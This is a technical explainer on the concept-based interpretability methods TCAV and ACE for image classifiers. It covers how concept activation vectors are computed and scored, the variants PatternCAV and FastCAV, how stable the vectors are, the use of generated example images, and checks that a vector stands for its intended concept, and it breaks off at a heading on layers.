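# Explaining image classifiers by concepts: what TCAV and ACE measure and how they differ

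## What a concept explanation is and what it is made from

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) and ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation) are two methods for explaining a trained image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes such as "zebra" or "police van". Both give explanations in terms of concepts, which are visual properties and parts that people have words for, like "striped" or "wheel". Each explanation applies to a whole class, so an analyst might learn, for example, that a small step towards "striped" raises the classifier's score for "zebra" in nearly all zebra photographs.

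Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) introduced TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In their conclusion, they listed automatically identifying concepts as future work. Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019) took this up with ACE in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, presented at NeurIPS, also a machine-learning conference. Been Kim and James Wexler co-wrote both papers.

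Researchers still use and adapt both methods. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) ran TCAV on skin-cancer classifiers in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. *ConEx* (2026) combines the two ideas by building concept vectors from concepts that an algorithm finds in each class's images. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) recommend TCAV for pathology in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, but report that concept-based methods remain underused because expert annotations of concepts are expensive and experts disagree about them.

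Kim and colleagues give the example of asking whether "striped" matters for "zebra". This question is about one particular network rather than about zebras, and answering it requires a few of that network's internal parts.

### The classifier, cut at one layer

An image enters the classifier as a long list of numbers, which give the intensity of each colour at each pixel. The list passes through a chain of layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one by multiplying, adding and applying a simple non-linear step. Training sets the multipliers. The last list contains one logit per class, which is the network's raw score for that class. Inception-V3, a network that both papers examine, produces 1,000 logits per picture, one for each class in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs.

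A final formula turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

TCAV uses the logit, which is the class score before this formula is applied. The zebra logit is the score for zebra alone, whereas the probability of "zebra" can rise just because the score for "horse" has fallen.

An image's activation at a layer is the list of numbers that the layer produces for it. If the list has $m$ numbers, we can treat them as the coordinates of a point in $m$-dimensional space, where images with similar lists have points that lie close together. In the convolutional networks that the two papers study, a layer's output is a block of numbers with width $w$, height $h$ and $c$ channels, which Kim and colleagues flatten into a single list of length $m = w \times h \times c$. A block 8 wide, 8 high and 1,000 channels deep would give points in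 64,000 dimensions. Distances, directions and flat dividing surfaces work in such a space much as they do in two dimensions.

Now choose one layer, $l$, and cut the chain there. The part before the cut is a function $f_l$ that takes the $n$ pixel values of an image $x$ to an activation; the part after the cut is a function $h_{l,k}$ that takes an activation to the logit of class $k$:

$$f_l:\mathbb{R}^n \to \mathbb{R}^m, \qquad h_{l,k}:\mathbb{R}^m \to \mathbb{R}, \qquad \text{logit of class } k = h_{l,k}(f_l(x))$$

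Cutting the network at layer $l$ does not change what it computes. A concept has to be present in the output of $f_l$, and $h_{l,k}$ determines whether it matters for class $k$. Any result therefore applies to the chosen layer, and cutting at another layer may give a different result.

The last piece is the gradient. The gradient of a logit lists, for each number that goes in, how fast the logit changes when that number rises slightly and the others stay as they are. Take an imaginary layer with only two numbers, and suppose that at a certain zebra photograph the gradient of the zebra logit is $(3, -1)$. Raising the first number by 0.01 then raises the logit by about 0.03, and raising the second by 0.01 lowers it by about 0.01. The same two slopes also give the rate of change for a step in any other direction. For a step along $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, which has length 1, the rate is

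$$3 \times 0.6 + (-1) \times 0.8 = 1.0$$

so the logit climbs by about 0.01 for a step of 0.01. This little sum is most of the mathematics in TCAV, because a concept will turn out to be a direction of this kind. Two cautions come with it. The slopes describe small steps only, and they belong to one image: $h_{l,k}$ is usually a curved function, so at another zebra's activation the same direction may lead downhill.

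### Saliency maps, and why Kim and colleagues wanted something else

Following the gradient back to the pixels also gives a saliency map, an image-sized picture that shows how sensitive the logit is to each pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) described an early version, which highlights the areas of a given image that matter for a given class. Later variants smooth the gradients or combine many of them, but the output is still a heatmap over one image.

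On a zebra photograph, the heatmap might be brightest over the animal's flank, which shows where the important pixels are. But the flank has stripes, black-and-white contrast, short fur and a curved outline, and the heatmap doesn't show which of these mattered. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) likewise criticises pixel maps for leaving out which concepts the model has detected. Some concepts also have no specific location. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a model that scores how much a picture looks like a doctor, and a user who wants to know whether the concept "woman" affected the score. Such a concept can be spread over the whole image, so no patch of bright pixels would represent it.

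Kim and colleagues had two objections of their own to saliency maps. First, each map depends on a single picture, so to draw a conclusion about a class, a user has to go through the pictures one by one and form an impression. Second, the user cannot choose what the map is about. In their example, the ears are brighter in the map for one cat photograph than in the map for another, which leaves unclear how important ears are for the class "cat". Averaging maps over many photographs would not resolve the first objection, because cats sit in different places and the average would mostly be a blur. The second objection seems harder to overcome, since pixels are not labeled with concepts.

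Kim et al. also doubted that saliency maps were reliable. They cite findings that networks with random weights yield maps similar to those of trained networks, and that adding a constant to the input can change a map considerably. In their own test, 50 people using saliency maps identified the more important of two concepts only 52% of the time, which is about chance. These findings are a reason to distrust the maps tested, but they don't show that TCAV is reliable. TCAV also relies on gradients of the same kind of network and needs its own tests.

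Kim and colleagues wanted a single number for a given concept and class. A user without training in machine learning should be able to get it for any concept that comes to mind, without retraining or altering the network. This makes TCAV different from building a model that is interpretable from the start, which takes a lot of work for someone who already has a model that works well. ACE also explains a model that has already been trained.

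*Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* shows heatmaps and TCAV scores side by side for a model that separates normal from abnormal images. The heatmaps mark red and blue areas on individual images, while TCAV gives each concept a score between 0 and 1 for each class. "Polyp" scored 0 for the normal class and 1 for the abnormal class, the latter with each of 20 pairs of example sets. "Instrument" had no significant effect. The polyp result is unsurprising, since every abnormal test image contained a polyp, but it describes a class in terms that doctors use, and a doctor can disagree with it.

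### A concept as a set of examples

Both methods specify a concept such as "polyp" or "striped" with example images instead of a definition in words. Kim and colleagues, who developed TCAV, describe an explanation as a translation of the model's states, which are combinations of pixel values and activations, into the concepts people think in. They use examples because nobody has a complete list of these concepts or a formula for any of them. For "curly", one might collect pictures of hairstyles and curly textures, and for "striped", photographs of striped things, with or without zebras. In TCAV, the pictures need not come from the training data, and the concept need not be one of the classes the network was trained to recognize.

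ACE, like TCAV, treats a concept as whatever a set of examples has in common, but its examples are segments, which are connected patches of similar pixels that the algorithm cuts from photographs of the class under study. Each concept is a group of segments that resemble one another. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that this definition is loose. They write that a "precise definition of a concept is not easy" and instead list desirable properties, including that different people should attach similar meanings to the examples.

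Other authors define a concept by its meaning. In *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations*, a concept is a high-level attribute of the data whose meaning a human has defined. On that view, a folder of striped photographs is only evidence of what "striped" means, and it may be poor evidence. Suppose the folder holds thirty pictures, mostly of shirts and upholstery, and the method has to tell them apart from random photographs. The thirty pictures share stripes, but they also share woven cloth, indoor light and a close viewpoint, and the random photographs mostly lack all of these. A method given only the pictures may learn any mixture of these properties, and the analyst will still call the result "striped" because that is the name of the folder.

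The definition leaves open whether the word fits and whether the network has anything that corresponds to it. Innani and colleagues warn that what a model has learned as "stroma", the supporting tissue around a tumour, can diverge from what pathologists mean by it, and that badly chosen examples can produce misleading explanations. They advise comparing the regions that the model associates with a concept against expert annotations. In ACE, naming comes last. The algorithm returns an unlabelled group of patches, and a person decides what they show, if they show any one thing.

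### Finding a concept and scoring it

Given the examples, both methods have two stages. The first looks for the concept in the activations of the chosen layer. The layer turns each concept example and each comparison image into a point, and the method looks for a direction that leads from the comparison points towards the concept points. This direction is called the concept activation vector (CAV). TCAV finds it by training a linear classifier to separate the two groups.

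The second stage scores the concept for a class. For each zebra photograph, TCAV computes the gradient of the zebra logit at the photograph's activation. It then uses the same sum as in the two-number example to find the rate at which the logit changes along the CAV, which is called the photograph's conceptual sensitivity. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which this rate is positive.

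In Schnoor and colleagues' account, the first stage tests whether the network encodes the concept, and the second tests whether its prediction uses the concept. A layer may separate striped from unstriped pictures well while the logit for "fire engine" hardly responds to a step in the direction of the "striped" CAV. Finding a good CAV for "striped" is therefore no evidence that stripes matter for any given class, and the second stage has to supply that evidence. It is harder to say how far a positive slope shows that the prediction uses the concept, and much of the later criticism of TCAV is about this question.

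TCAV and ACE differ in the first stage, where the examples of a concept are obtained. In TCAV, a person decides which concept to test and supplies its examples. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* suggests that this requirement may be one reason medical imaging has made little use of concept-based explanation. Besides the labour, Ghorbani and colleagues worry that the number of concepts one could test is unlimited and that people may test the wrong ones. Someone who suspects that stripes matter for "zebra" will collect images of stripes, get a high score and stop, even if dry grass in the background also matters. ACE needs only the classifier and a set of images from the class. It cuts the images into segments, groups segments with similar activations, and treats each group as the examples of one concept.

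The second stage is the same in both methods because ACE uses the TCAV score. Ghorbani and colleagues note that any other measure of a concept's importance could replace it, and *Post-hoc Self-explanation of CNNs* (2026) describes a successor, CONE-SHAP, that uses SHAP instead, a method that divides a prediction among its contributing features by a rule from game theory. As published, though, ACE has whatever flaws the TCAV score has, plus the risks of its own way of finding concepts. With TCAV, the analyst supplies the concept "striped" and gets a score for it, whereas ACE returns a ranked set of image patches for "zebra" and the analyst has to check whether any of them are stripes.

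## Turning example images into a concept vector

TCAV's first stage turns a set of example images into a concept activation vector (CAV), which has one number for each activation in the chosen layer. The procedure is short, but nearly every step involves a choice, and later researchers have proposed changing several of those made in 2018.

### Choosing the images and the layer

The analyst first collects example images of the concept. Kim and colleagues took some from existing collections of hand-labelled textures, objects or faces, and others from an image search engine. For the class "dumbbell", they gathered only 30 search-engine pictures per concept and found "arms" more important than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with earlier work, in which a picture synthesised to excite a network's dumbbell neuron showed an arm holding the weight. Thirty pictures were enough in this case,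 but they may not be enough in others.

The comparison images are usually random photographs, often from the classifier's own training set. Since the vector can reflect any difference between the two groups of images, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recommend taking both groups from the same class. They study classifiers that rely on misleading cues, such as one that uses a watermark to decide whether a person is smiling. If most watermarked photographs show smiling people, a vector from unwatermarked to watermarked photographs will point partly towards smiling. Using only photographs of smiling people removes most of this problem. The advice doesn't suit every concept, since applying it to the concept "striped" and the class "zebra" would require photographs of zebras without stripes.

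The analyst also has to choose a layer. Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers could pick out colours at every layer of the networks they examined, but did better on objects and people in the later layers. Delzer and Bender say that analysts usually choose one of the deeper layers, though some concepts are clearer in earlier ones. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet50, a common convolutional network, from scratch and ranked texture concepts by how early and how well each of its four blocks separated them from random images. "Wave" ranked first in the first block and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout.

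Flattening the layer's block of numbers into one list gives each position in the image its own set of coordinates, so stripes in the top left corner and stripes in the bottom right corner move the activation in different directions. An alternative is to take the mean or maximum of each channel over all positions, which cuts the earlier example from 64,000 dimensions to 1,000. Delzer and Bender suggest that this may reduce noise as well as memory use, and they choose between mean and maximum by experiment. However, the resulting vector no longer contains any information about where in the image the concept appears.

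### From two groups of points to one direction

The linear classifier that TCAV trains on the two groups has one weight per activation, collected in a list $w$, and a constant $b$. For a picture with activation $a$ it computes

$$w \cdot a + b$$

and assigns the point to the concept if the result is positive. The points where the result is exactly zero form the boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a flat surface in more. If $a$ and $a'$ both lie on the boundary, then $w \cdot (a - a') = 0$, so $w$ is perpendicular to every direction within it. In other words, $w$ is the normal to the boundary, and it points to the concept's side. Dividing it by its length gives the CAV:

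$$v = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Suppose a layer has two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The concept points scatter evenly around their mean $(3, 1)$, and the comparison points scatter in the same way around $(1, 2)$. The difference between the means is $(3, 1) - (1, 2) = (2, -1)$. Its length is $\sqrt{2^2 + 1^2} \approx 2.236$, so the unit vector is $(0.894, -0.447)$. With equally many points in each group, the best boundary is the line perpendicular to this vector through the midpoint $(2, 1.5)$, or $2a_1 - a_2 = 2.5$. The left side equals $2 \times 3 - 1 = 5$ at the concept mean and $2 \times 1 - 2 = 0$ at the comparison mean, so the two means lie on opposite sides of the line. Moving towards the concept raises the first activation and lowers the second by half as much.

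In a real network such as ResNet50, the last convolutional layer produces 100,352 activations per picture, while an analyst might have 60 concept images and 60 comparison images. With so few points in so many dimensions, a boundary that separates the two sets perfectly almost always exists, whatever the pictures show, and usually infinitely many do. The training rule determines which one the analyst gets. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) reports that the original TCAV code uses a linear support vector machine (SVM) by default, which penalises points that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The code also offers logistic regression, which fits the probability that a point belongs to the concept. The code's default training procedure involves random steps, so the same pictures can give slightly different vectors on two runs.

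### Why the classifier's weights can miss the concept

The classifier finds a direction that separates two groups, but TCAV needs the direction in which activations change as the concept becomes stronger. These directions can differ. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) attributes the difference to distractors, meaning anything in the activations unrelated to whether the concept is present, including noise and other concepts.

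A small invented case shows how this happens. Let the first activation be the amount of stripes plus the brightness of the picture, and let the second be the brightness alone:

$$a_1 = s + d, \qquad a_2 = d$$

Here $s$ is 1 for striped pictures and 0 for the others, and the brightness $d$ has the same distribution in both groups. Since $a_1 - a_2 = s$, a classifier with the weights $(1, -1)$ separates the groups perfectly. The second activation contains no information about stripes and gets a weight of $-1$ only because subtracting it cancels the brightness in the first. If we add stripes to a picture without changing its brightness, the activation moves from $(d, d)$ to $(1 + d, d)$, which is a step along $(1, 0)$, 45 degrees away from the classifier's vector.

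This error can produce a false result in TCAV's second stage. If a class's logit is $a_2$, so that only brightness matters, its gradient is $(0, 1)$ for every image. The logit doesn't change along the true direction $(1, 0)$, but its rate of change along the classifier's unit vector $(0.707, -0.707)$ is $-0.707$. TCAV would therefore indicate that stripes count against this class in every image, even though they don't affect its logit.

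Pahde and colleagues ran a similar experiment with simulated points. They built a model that ignored the concept, then rotated the distractor through a range of angles. The sensitivity measured with an SVM's vector should have been zero at every angle, but it varied with the angle. They also found that the vector depends on the units of the activations. If one activation takes values a thousand times larger than before, the classifier needs a much smaller weight for it, so the vector tilts away from that activation even if it is the one that carries the concept. Rescaling the activations before training the classifier addresses this, but they note that people who train CAVs commonly skip that step.

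### Averaging instead of training a classifier

The remedy that Pahde and colleagues propose, called PatternCAV, reverses the regression. A classifier predicts the concept label from the activations. PatternCAV instead predicts each activation separately from the label $t$, and the slopes of these predictions form the vector:

$$v_{\text{pattern}} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}[a, t]}{\sigma_t^2} \;\propto\; \mu_C - \mu_R$$

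The numerator is the covariance of each activation with the label, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the label. When the label only records whether an image has the concept, the result points from the mean of the comparison activations, $\mu_R$, to the mean of the concept activations, $\mu_C$. Computing it requires no training. In the brightness example, both groups have the same average brightness, so it cancels and leaves $(1, 0)$, the correct direction.

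Brightness cancels only if its average is the same in both groups. If the striped pictures are brighter by 0.5 on average, the difference of means becomes $(1.5, 0.5)$, which includes some brightness. Averaging removes distractors that vary in the same way within both groups, but not those that differ between the groups. A classifier's vector would still be $(1, -1)$ in this example, so choosing comparison images well is at least as important for PatternCAV as for a classifier.

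To test the idea on real networks, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images that differed only in the concept. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and changed one body part of computer-generated birds. They took the change in activation between the images in each pair as the true direction of the concept. In VGG16, an older convolutional network, PatternCAV was closer to this direction than the SVM's vector at all 13 convolutional layers on all three datasets, although the SVM was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. The comparison somewhat favours PatternCAV, because the average change over a set of pairs is itself a difference of means. Still, a concept vector should capture that change if it is used to measure how a logit responds when the concept is added.

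Pahde and colleagues also used the bird images to test the final TCAV scores. Each class had one defining part and all other parts were random, so they measured how far the score for the defining part lay from the neutral value of 0.5. PatternCAV reached the maximum distance on all three networks, while vectors from classifiers fell short on two of them. Scores of 0 and 1 are equally far from 0.5, so this measure shows that TCAV detected an effect but not that it got the sign right. Pahde and colleagues say that classifier weights may be the better choice for applications that only need to detect whether a concept is present in an image.

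FastCAV, the method of Schmalwasser and colleagues, starts from computing time instead. It subtracts the mean of all the activations, $\mu_{\text{all}}$, from the mean of the concept activations and scales the result to length 1. With $n$ concept images and $N$ comparison images,

$$\mu_C - \mu_{\text{all}} = \mu_C - \frac{n\mu_C + N\mu_R}{n + N} = \frac{N}{n + N}\,(\mu_C - \mu_R)$$

so FastCAV has the same direction as PatternCAV. In the earlier two-dimensional case with equal groups, the overall mean is $(2, 1.5)$ and the difference is $(1, -0.5)$, half as long as $(2, -1)$ but with the same unit vector. The results of the two papers are thus evidence about one method under two names.

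Schmalwasser and colleagues tested FastCAV on eight networks trained on ImageNet, using 60 concept images and 60 random images at a time. It was 46 times faster than an SVM on average. For EVA-02-L/14, one of the largest networks, computing a vector took about 6 seconds instead of 302. The two methods were about equally accurate in telling concept images from random ones. For Inception-V3, for example, accuracy was 0.95 with FastCAV and 0.93 with the SVM. The methods differed more in stability. To measure it, the researchers kept the concept images fixed, drew 30 different sets of random images and compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. For Inception-V3, the average similarity between two vectors was 0.80 with FastCAV and only 0.34 with the SVM. A similarity of 0.34 corresponds to an angle of about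 70 degrees between two vectors for the same concept.

Schmalwasser and colleagues present FastCAV as a replacement for the SVM that leads to equivalent insights, which seems to conflict with the finding that classifier weights can point in the wrong direction. Their own derivation explains when each is right. Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two groups, gives the direction

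$$\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_C - \mu_R)$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary together within the groups. If every activation varies equally and independently of the others, $\Sigma^{-1}$ only changes the length, and the discriminant agrees with FastCAV. An SVM comes close to the discriminant when there are many more activations than images. But in the brightness example the two activations rise and fall together, and $\Sigma^{-1}$ turns $(1, 0)$ into nearly $(1, -1)$. Schmalwasser and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are strong. In their measurements the average similarity between FastCAV and the SVM's vector was between 0.81 and 0.90, depending on the network, which corresponds to angles of 26 to 36 degrees. That gap didn't change the order of the concepts in the TCAV examples they discuss, but it leaves room for other cases in which it would.

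### Setting one concept against another

The analyst can also use images of other concepts, rather than random photographs, for comparison. Kim and colleagues point out that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs with similar directions, and they propose relative CAVs to tell them apart. The analyst gets a relative CAV by training the classifier on examples of one concept against examples of another. With three textures, "striped", "dotted" and "meshed", the vector for "striped" comes from comparing the striped pictures with the dotted and meshed ones together. Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many of their published experiments, including the one on stripes and zebras.

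Suppose the mean activation is $(0, 0)$ for random photographs, $(4, 1)$ for striped pictures and $(4, -1)$ for dotted ones. The first activation responds to any regular pattern, and the second distinguishes stripes from dots. If we subtract the random mean from each of the other two, the resulting concept vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.88, so a class that responds to one will very often respond to the other. Subtracting the dotted mean from the striped mean instead gives $(0, 2)$, which leaves out what the two textures have in common.

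A high score with a relative CAV means that moving from dots towards stripes raises the class's logit. It doesn't show that stripes would raise the logit compared with a plain surface. Conversely, a logit that depends only on the first activation rises with any regular pattern, including stripes, but has zero sensitivity along the relative vector. An analyst who wants to compare stripes with a plain surface also needs the ordinary vector.

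### How many images are enough

Wenkmann and Garreau studied how much a CAV changes when the analyst draws a new set of random images. They add up the variances of all the vector's entries and show that this total falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images. For logistic regression, their theorem states that

$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma_\beta)$$

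Here $\beta_N$ is the vector computed with $N$ random images, $\beta_\infty$ is its limit as $N$ grows, and the right-hand side is a normal distribution with a fixed spread. The theorem assumes that the vector converges, that the random images surround the mean of the concept images in activation space, and that extreme activations are rare. Wenkmann and Garreau prove similar results for SVMs and for the difference of means. For the difference of means, the concept mean stays fixed and the comparison mean is an average of $N$ independent points, so the total variance is the variance of one such point divided by $N$.

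The experiments used values of $N$ from 10 to 300, with 50 vectors computed at each size and the whole procedure repeated ten times. The main image results come from a ResNet-50 with concepts such as "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted", but the pattern also held for other image classifiers and for models for text and tabular data. Raising $N$ from 30 to 300 random images cuts the variance to a tenth, and the typical distance from the settled vector to about a third.

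They recommend the difference of means for anyone who needs a stable direction, with as many random images as the available compute allows. They don't recommend a single number of images for all cases, because the variance at a given $N$ depends on the layer and the details of the training. They give different advice for stabilising the TCAV score, since the score can keep fluctuating after the vector has stabilised.

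Concept images are usually harder to collect than random ones. Wenkmann and Garreau hold the concept examples fixed, so $\beta_\infty$ is the best vector for that folder of images. A second analyst with a different folder of striped pictures would get a different vector. If both groups are random samples with the same scatter, the variance of the difference of means is proportional to $1/n + 1/N$ for $n$ concept images and $N$ random ones. With 30 concept images and 300 random ones, about 91% of the variance comes from the concept images, so adding more random images will hardly reduce it.

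Schnoor and colleagues warn that very unequal groups also make a classifier's accuracy hard to interpret. With 30 concept images and 970 random ones, a classifier that labels every image "random" is right 97% of the time.

Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 images for the concept folder. They varied the size of both groups together on three networks and found that FastCAV's accuracy stayed high when each group had more than 60 images. Sixty is twice the number Kim and colleagues used for "dumbbell", and more than many ready-made concepts have. Wenkmann and Garreau put the average at about 50 examples per concept in Broden, a labelled collection that many CAV studies use.

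### Generated images as concept examples

An image generator could in principle supply as many example images of a concept as the analyst wants. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, tested this for 41 concepts, from "cracked" and "leather" to "guitarist". They used three generators, Flux 1.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-Image-1, to produce 200 images each per concept from fixed prompts. They then computed difference-of-means vectors from the generated images and from real ones, in the last two convolutional layers of four classifiers. Their main results use Visual-TCAV, a later variant of TCAV that averages each channel over the image instead of flattening the activations.

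The cosine similarity between the vector from generated images and the vector from real images averaged 0.54 for Flux and GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion, an angle of roughly 55 degrees. It varied widely between concepts, ranging from 0.70 to 0.82 for "guitarist" and from 0.16 to 0.31 for "cast iron", depending on the generator.

The generated pictures were also less varied. When Astolfi and colleagues split the pictures of one concept into two halves and computed a vector from each, the two vectors agreed more closely for generated pictures than for real ones, at every sample size. An analyst who chose pictures by how stable their vector was would therefore prefer the generated ones, even though their vector points in a different direction from that of the real pictures. The prompts may partly explain the difference. The prompt for textures asked for a realistic close-up and encouraged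 rich, colourful surfaces, and a vector can pick up closeness and colour as easily as the texture itself.

The vectors also led to different explanations. Visual-TCAV's importance scores, which measure the size of a concept's contribution, differed by about 0.04 on average between real and generated examples. This difference is small, but so are the changes in score when the concept is removed. When Astolfi and colleagues used an image editor to remove the concept from the class's pictures, the score fell by an average of 0.031 with vectors from real examples, but by only 0.013 to 0.016 with vectors from generated ones. These results are for examples generated from one fixed prompt per type of concept. Astolfi and colleagues leave open whether adapting the generators with a few real examples would bring the vectors closer together.

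## Checking that the vector stands for the intended concept

Astolfi and colleagues computed CAVs from generated images. These vectors agreed well with one another but only partly with vectors from real images, so a CAV can be stable and still stand for something other than the intended concept. An analyst can check for this before scoring any class. Most of the checks take little effort, but a bad vector can pass several of them.

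### Accuracy on unseen images

A first check is the accuracy of the linear classifier that produced the CAV, measured on images left out of its training. Accuracy on the training images is useless for this, because with so few images in so many dimensions the classifier would almost always separate them perfectly, even with shuffled labels. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained classifiers for 148 kinds of object in a late layer of ResNet50, using 50 images with the object and 50 without it. All 148 classified every training image correctly, but their average accuracy on 200 new images per object was 81%, where guessing would give 50%.

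Kim and colleagues used a test set one third the size of the training set, which means 40 test pictures for 120 training pictures. With 40 test pictures, a classifier whose true accuracy is 80% would typically score between 74% and 86%, so small differences in accuracy between concepts may be due to chance.

They use this accuracy to estimate where in a network each concept is learned, and find that colours are recognisable at every layer, and objects and people mainly at later ones. They treat the figures as a lower bound. A classifier's success shows that the layer contains information about the concept, but a classifier can fail even when the information is there, because it can only separate examples with a flat boundary.

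High accuracy doesn't establish what the vector represents, either. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed this by training vectors without any examples of the concept. For "horse", they ran the trained classifier on pictures without horses and collected 50 that it mistook for horses. They then trained a second classifier to tell these 50 pictures from other horseless ones, and tested it on recognising horses. Across the 148 concepts, classifiers of this kind averaged 74% accuracy, only seven points below the ordinary ones. The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which appear in similar rooms.

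Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary classifiers rely heavily on spurious correlations, features that help to predict the concept but aren't necessary for it, such as grass in the case of horses. Their figures probably overstate the problem, because the misclassified pictures already lie on the horse side of the first boundary. A vector trained on them will therefore point partly in the same direction as the first vector, whatever caused the mistakes. Some of the pictures may also show cows, and a vector that responds to four legs and a coat has captured part of a horse's appearance. Still, an analyst who sees 74% would be wrong to conclude that the vector must have come from pictures of horses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the same point about classifiers trained on activations in general, and attributes much of the risk to the high number of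 dimensions.

### Looking at what the vector picks out

Kim and colleagues also checked their vectors by eye. They took pictures that were not used to train the CAV and ranked them by the cosine similarity between each picture's activation and the CAV. When they ranked pictures of stripes with a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which are common on business suits and ties, so the vector evidently reflects clothing as well as the job. When they ranked neckties with a vector for "model women", the top three all showed women wearing neckties. A ranking can therefore reveal what the training examples had in common besides their label, and Kim and colleagues suggest using rankings to uncover such biases.

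If all the pictures an analyst ranks show cars on roads, the top ones will too, whether the vector responds to the car or to the road. To tell the two apart, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues ranked 100 car pictures with an ordinary CAV, and then again with a vector trained to match outlines that mark where the car is in each picture. The ordinary CAV gave higher ranks to wide scenes with roads, buildings and vegetation, while the outline-trained vector gave higher ranks to close views of shiny car parts. They also repeat Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi's advice to look at pictures from the whole ranking instead of only the extremes.

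Another visual check, activation maximisation, generates a new picture. The program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels so that the activation points more closely along the CAV. Kim and colleagues did this for a knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies, and judged that the results reflected the concepts. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues maximise

$$\frac{f_l(x) \cdot v}{\lVert f_l(x) \rVert}$$

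which on its own tends to produce fine-grained noise. They therefore rotate, rescale and crop the picture at random after each step, which favours patterns that survive such changes. Their pictures for "boat" contained water, and those for "horse" contained grass or hay. The picture for "car" contained road and vegetation, both of which became much fainter after they had removed the component that the "car" vector shared with the vector trained on mistakes.

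Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues give two reasons for caution about such pictures. The pictures seem to help people little more than photographs that strongly activate the same direction, and networks process them differently from photographs. The person looking also knows the label, so someone who expects a car will find one and may ignore the road. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observe that researchers scrutinise vectors discovered by an algorithm, because these have no name, but rarely question vectors that come from a named folder.

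### The choice of example dataset

A different collection of images may give a different vector for the same concept, and none of the checks so far would detect this. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), using a ResNet18, a smaller version of ResNet50, that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They computed CAVs for 32 concepts from each of two labelled collections, ADE20k with about 19,700 images and Pascal with about 10,100. They measured how well each vector detects its concept by its AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept ranks above a random image without it. The AUC averaged 92% for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. Yet the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, an angle of roughly 85 degrees. For "rock" the similarity was slightly below zero.

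The explanations changed along with the vectors. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which explains a class with a weighted list of concepts. The list for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when they used ADE20k, but plaything and road when they used Pascal.

They suspect that the contents of the collections are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. They advise analysts to choose examples that resemble the network's training data, and conclude that an explanation applies only to images like those in the example dataset. They admit the advice is hard to follow, because few large collections have concept labels.

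Two nearly perpendicular vectors don't show that the network represents rocks in two unrelated ways. As the brightness example showed, a classifier's weights depend on everything that varies among its training images, so two collections can give different weights even if adding a rock changes the activation in the same way in both. Later results from Astolfi and colleagues fit this reading. They used differences of means on pooled activations, and even their vectors from generated and real pictures were much more alike than the two rock vectors. The comparison is loose because the networks and concepts were different, but it suggests that the rock vectors differ so much partly because of how they were computed.

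Ramaswamy and colleagues raise a separate doubt about the concepts in such collections. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" seems to assume that the network first recognises the toilet and then infers the bathroom. If so, toilets should be easier to recognise than bathrooms. To test this, the researchers trained linear classifiers for the concepts on the output of a ResNet18 and compared them with the scene network's performance on its own classes. They measured both by average precision, which is high when a ranking puts the correct images first, and adjusted it so that rare and common categories are comparable. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, the collection that contains both ADE20k and Pascal, and 37.5% for the scene classes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five concepts that mattered most in its explanation ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" down to 9.6% for "screen door".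 That explanation came from another concept-based method, IBD, but many TCAV users take their concepts from the same collection.

They recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, and treat this as a necessary condition for a correct explanation. This may be too strict, because the whole scene network was trained to recognize its classes, while each concept got only a linear classifier on features that were already fixed. A network could also use large, plainly visible toilets without being able to detect every toilet in a collection of images. It is still sensible to distrust a vector for a concept that the classifier can barely detect.

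### Vectors from different layers

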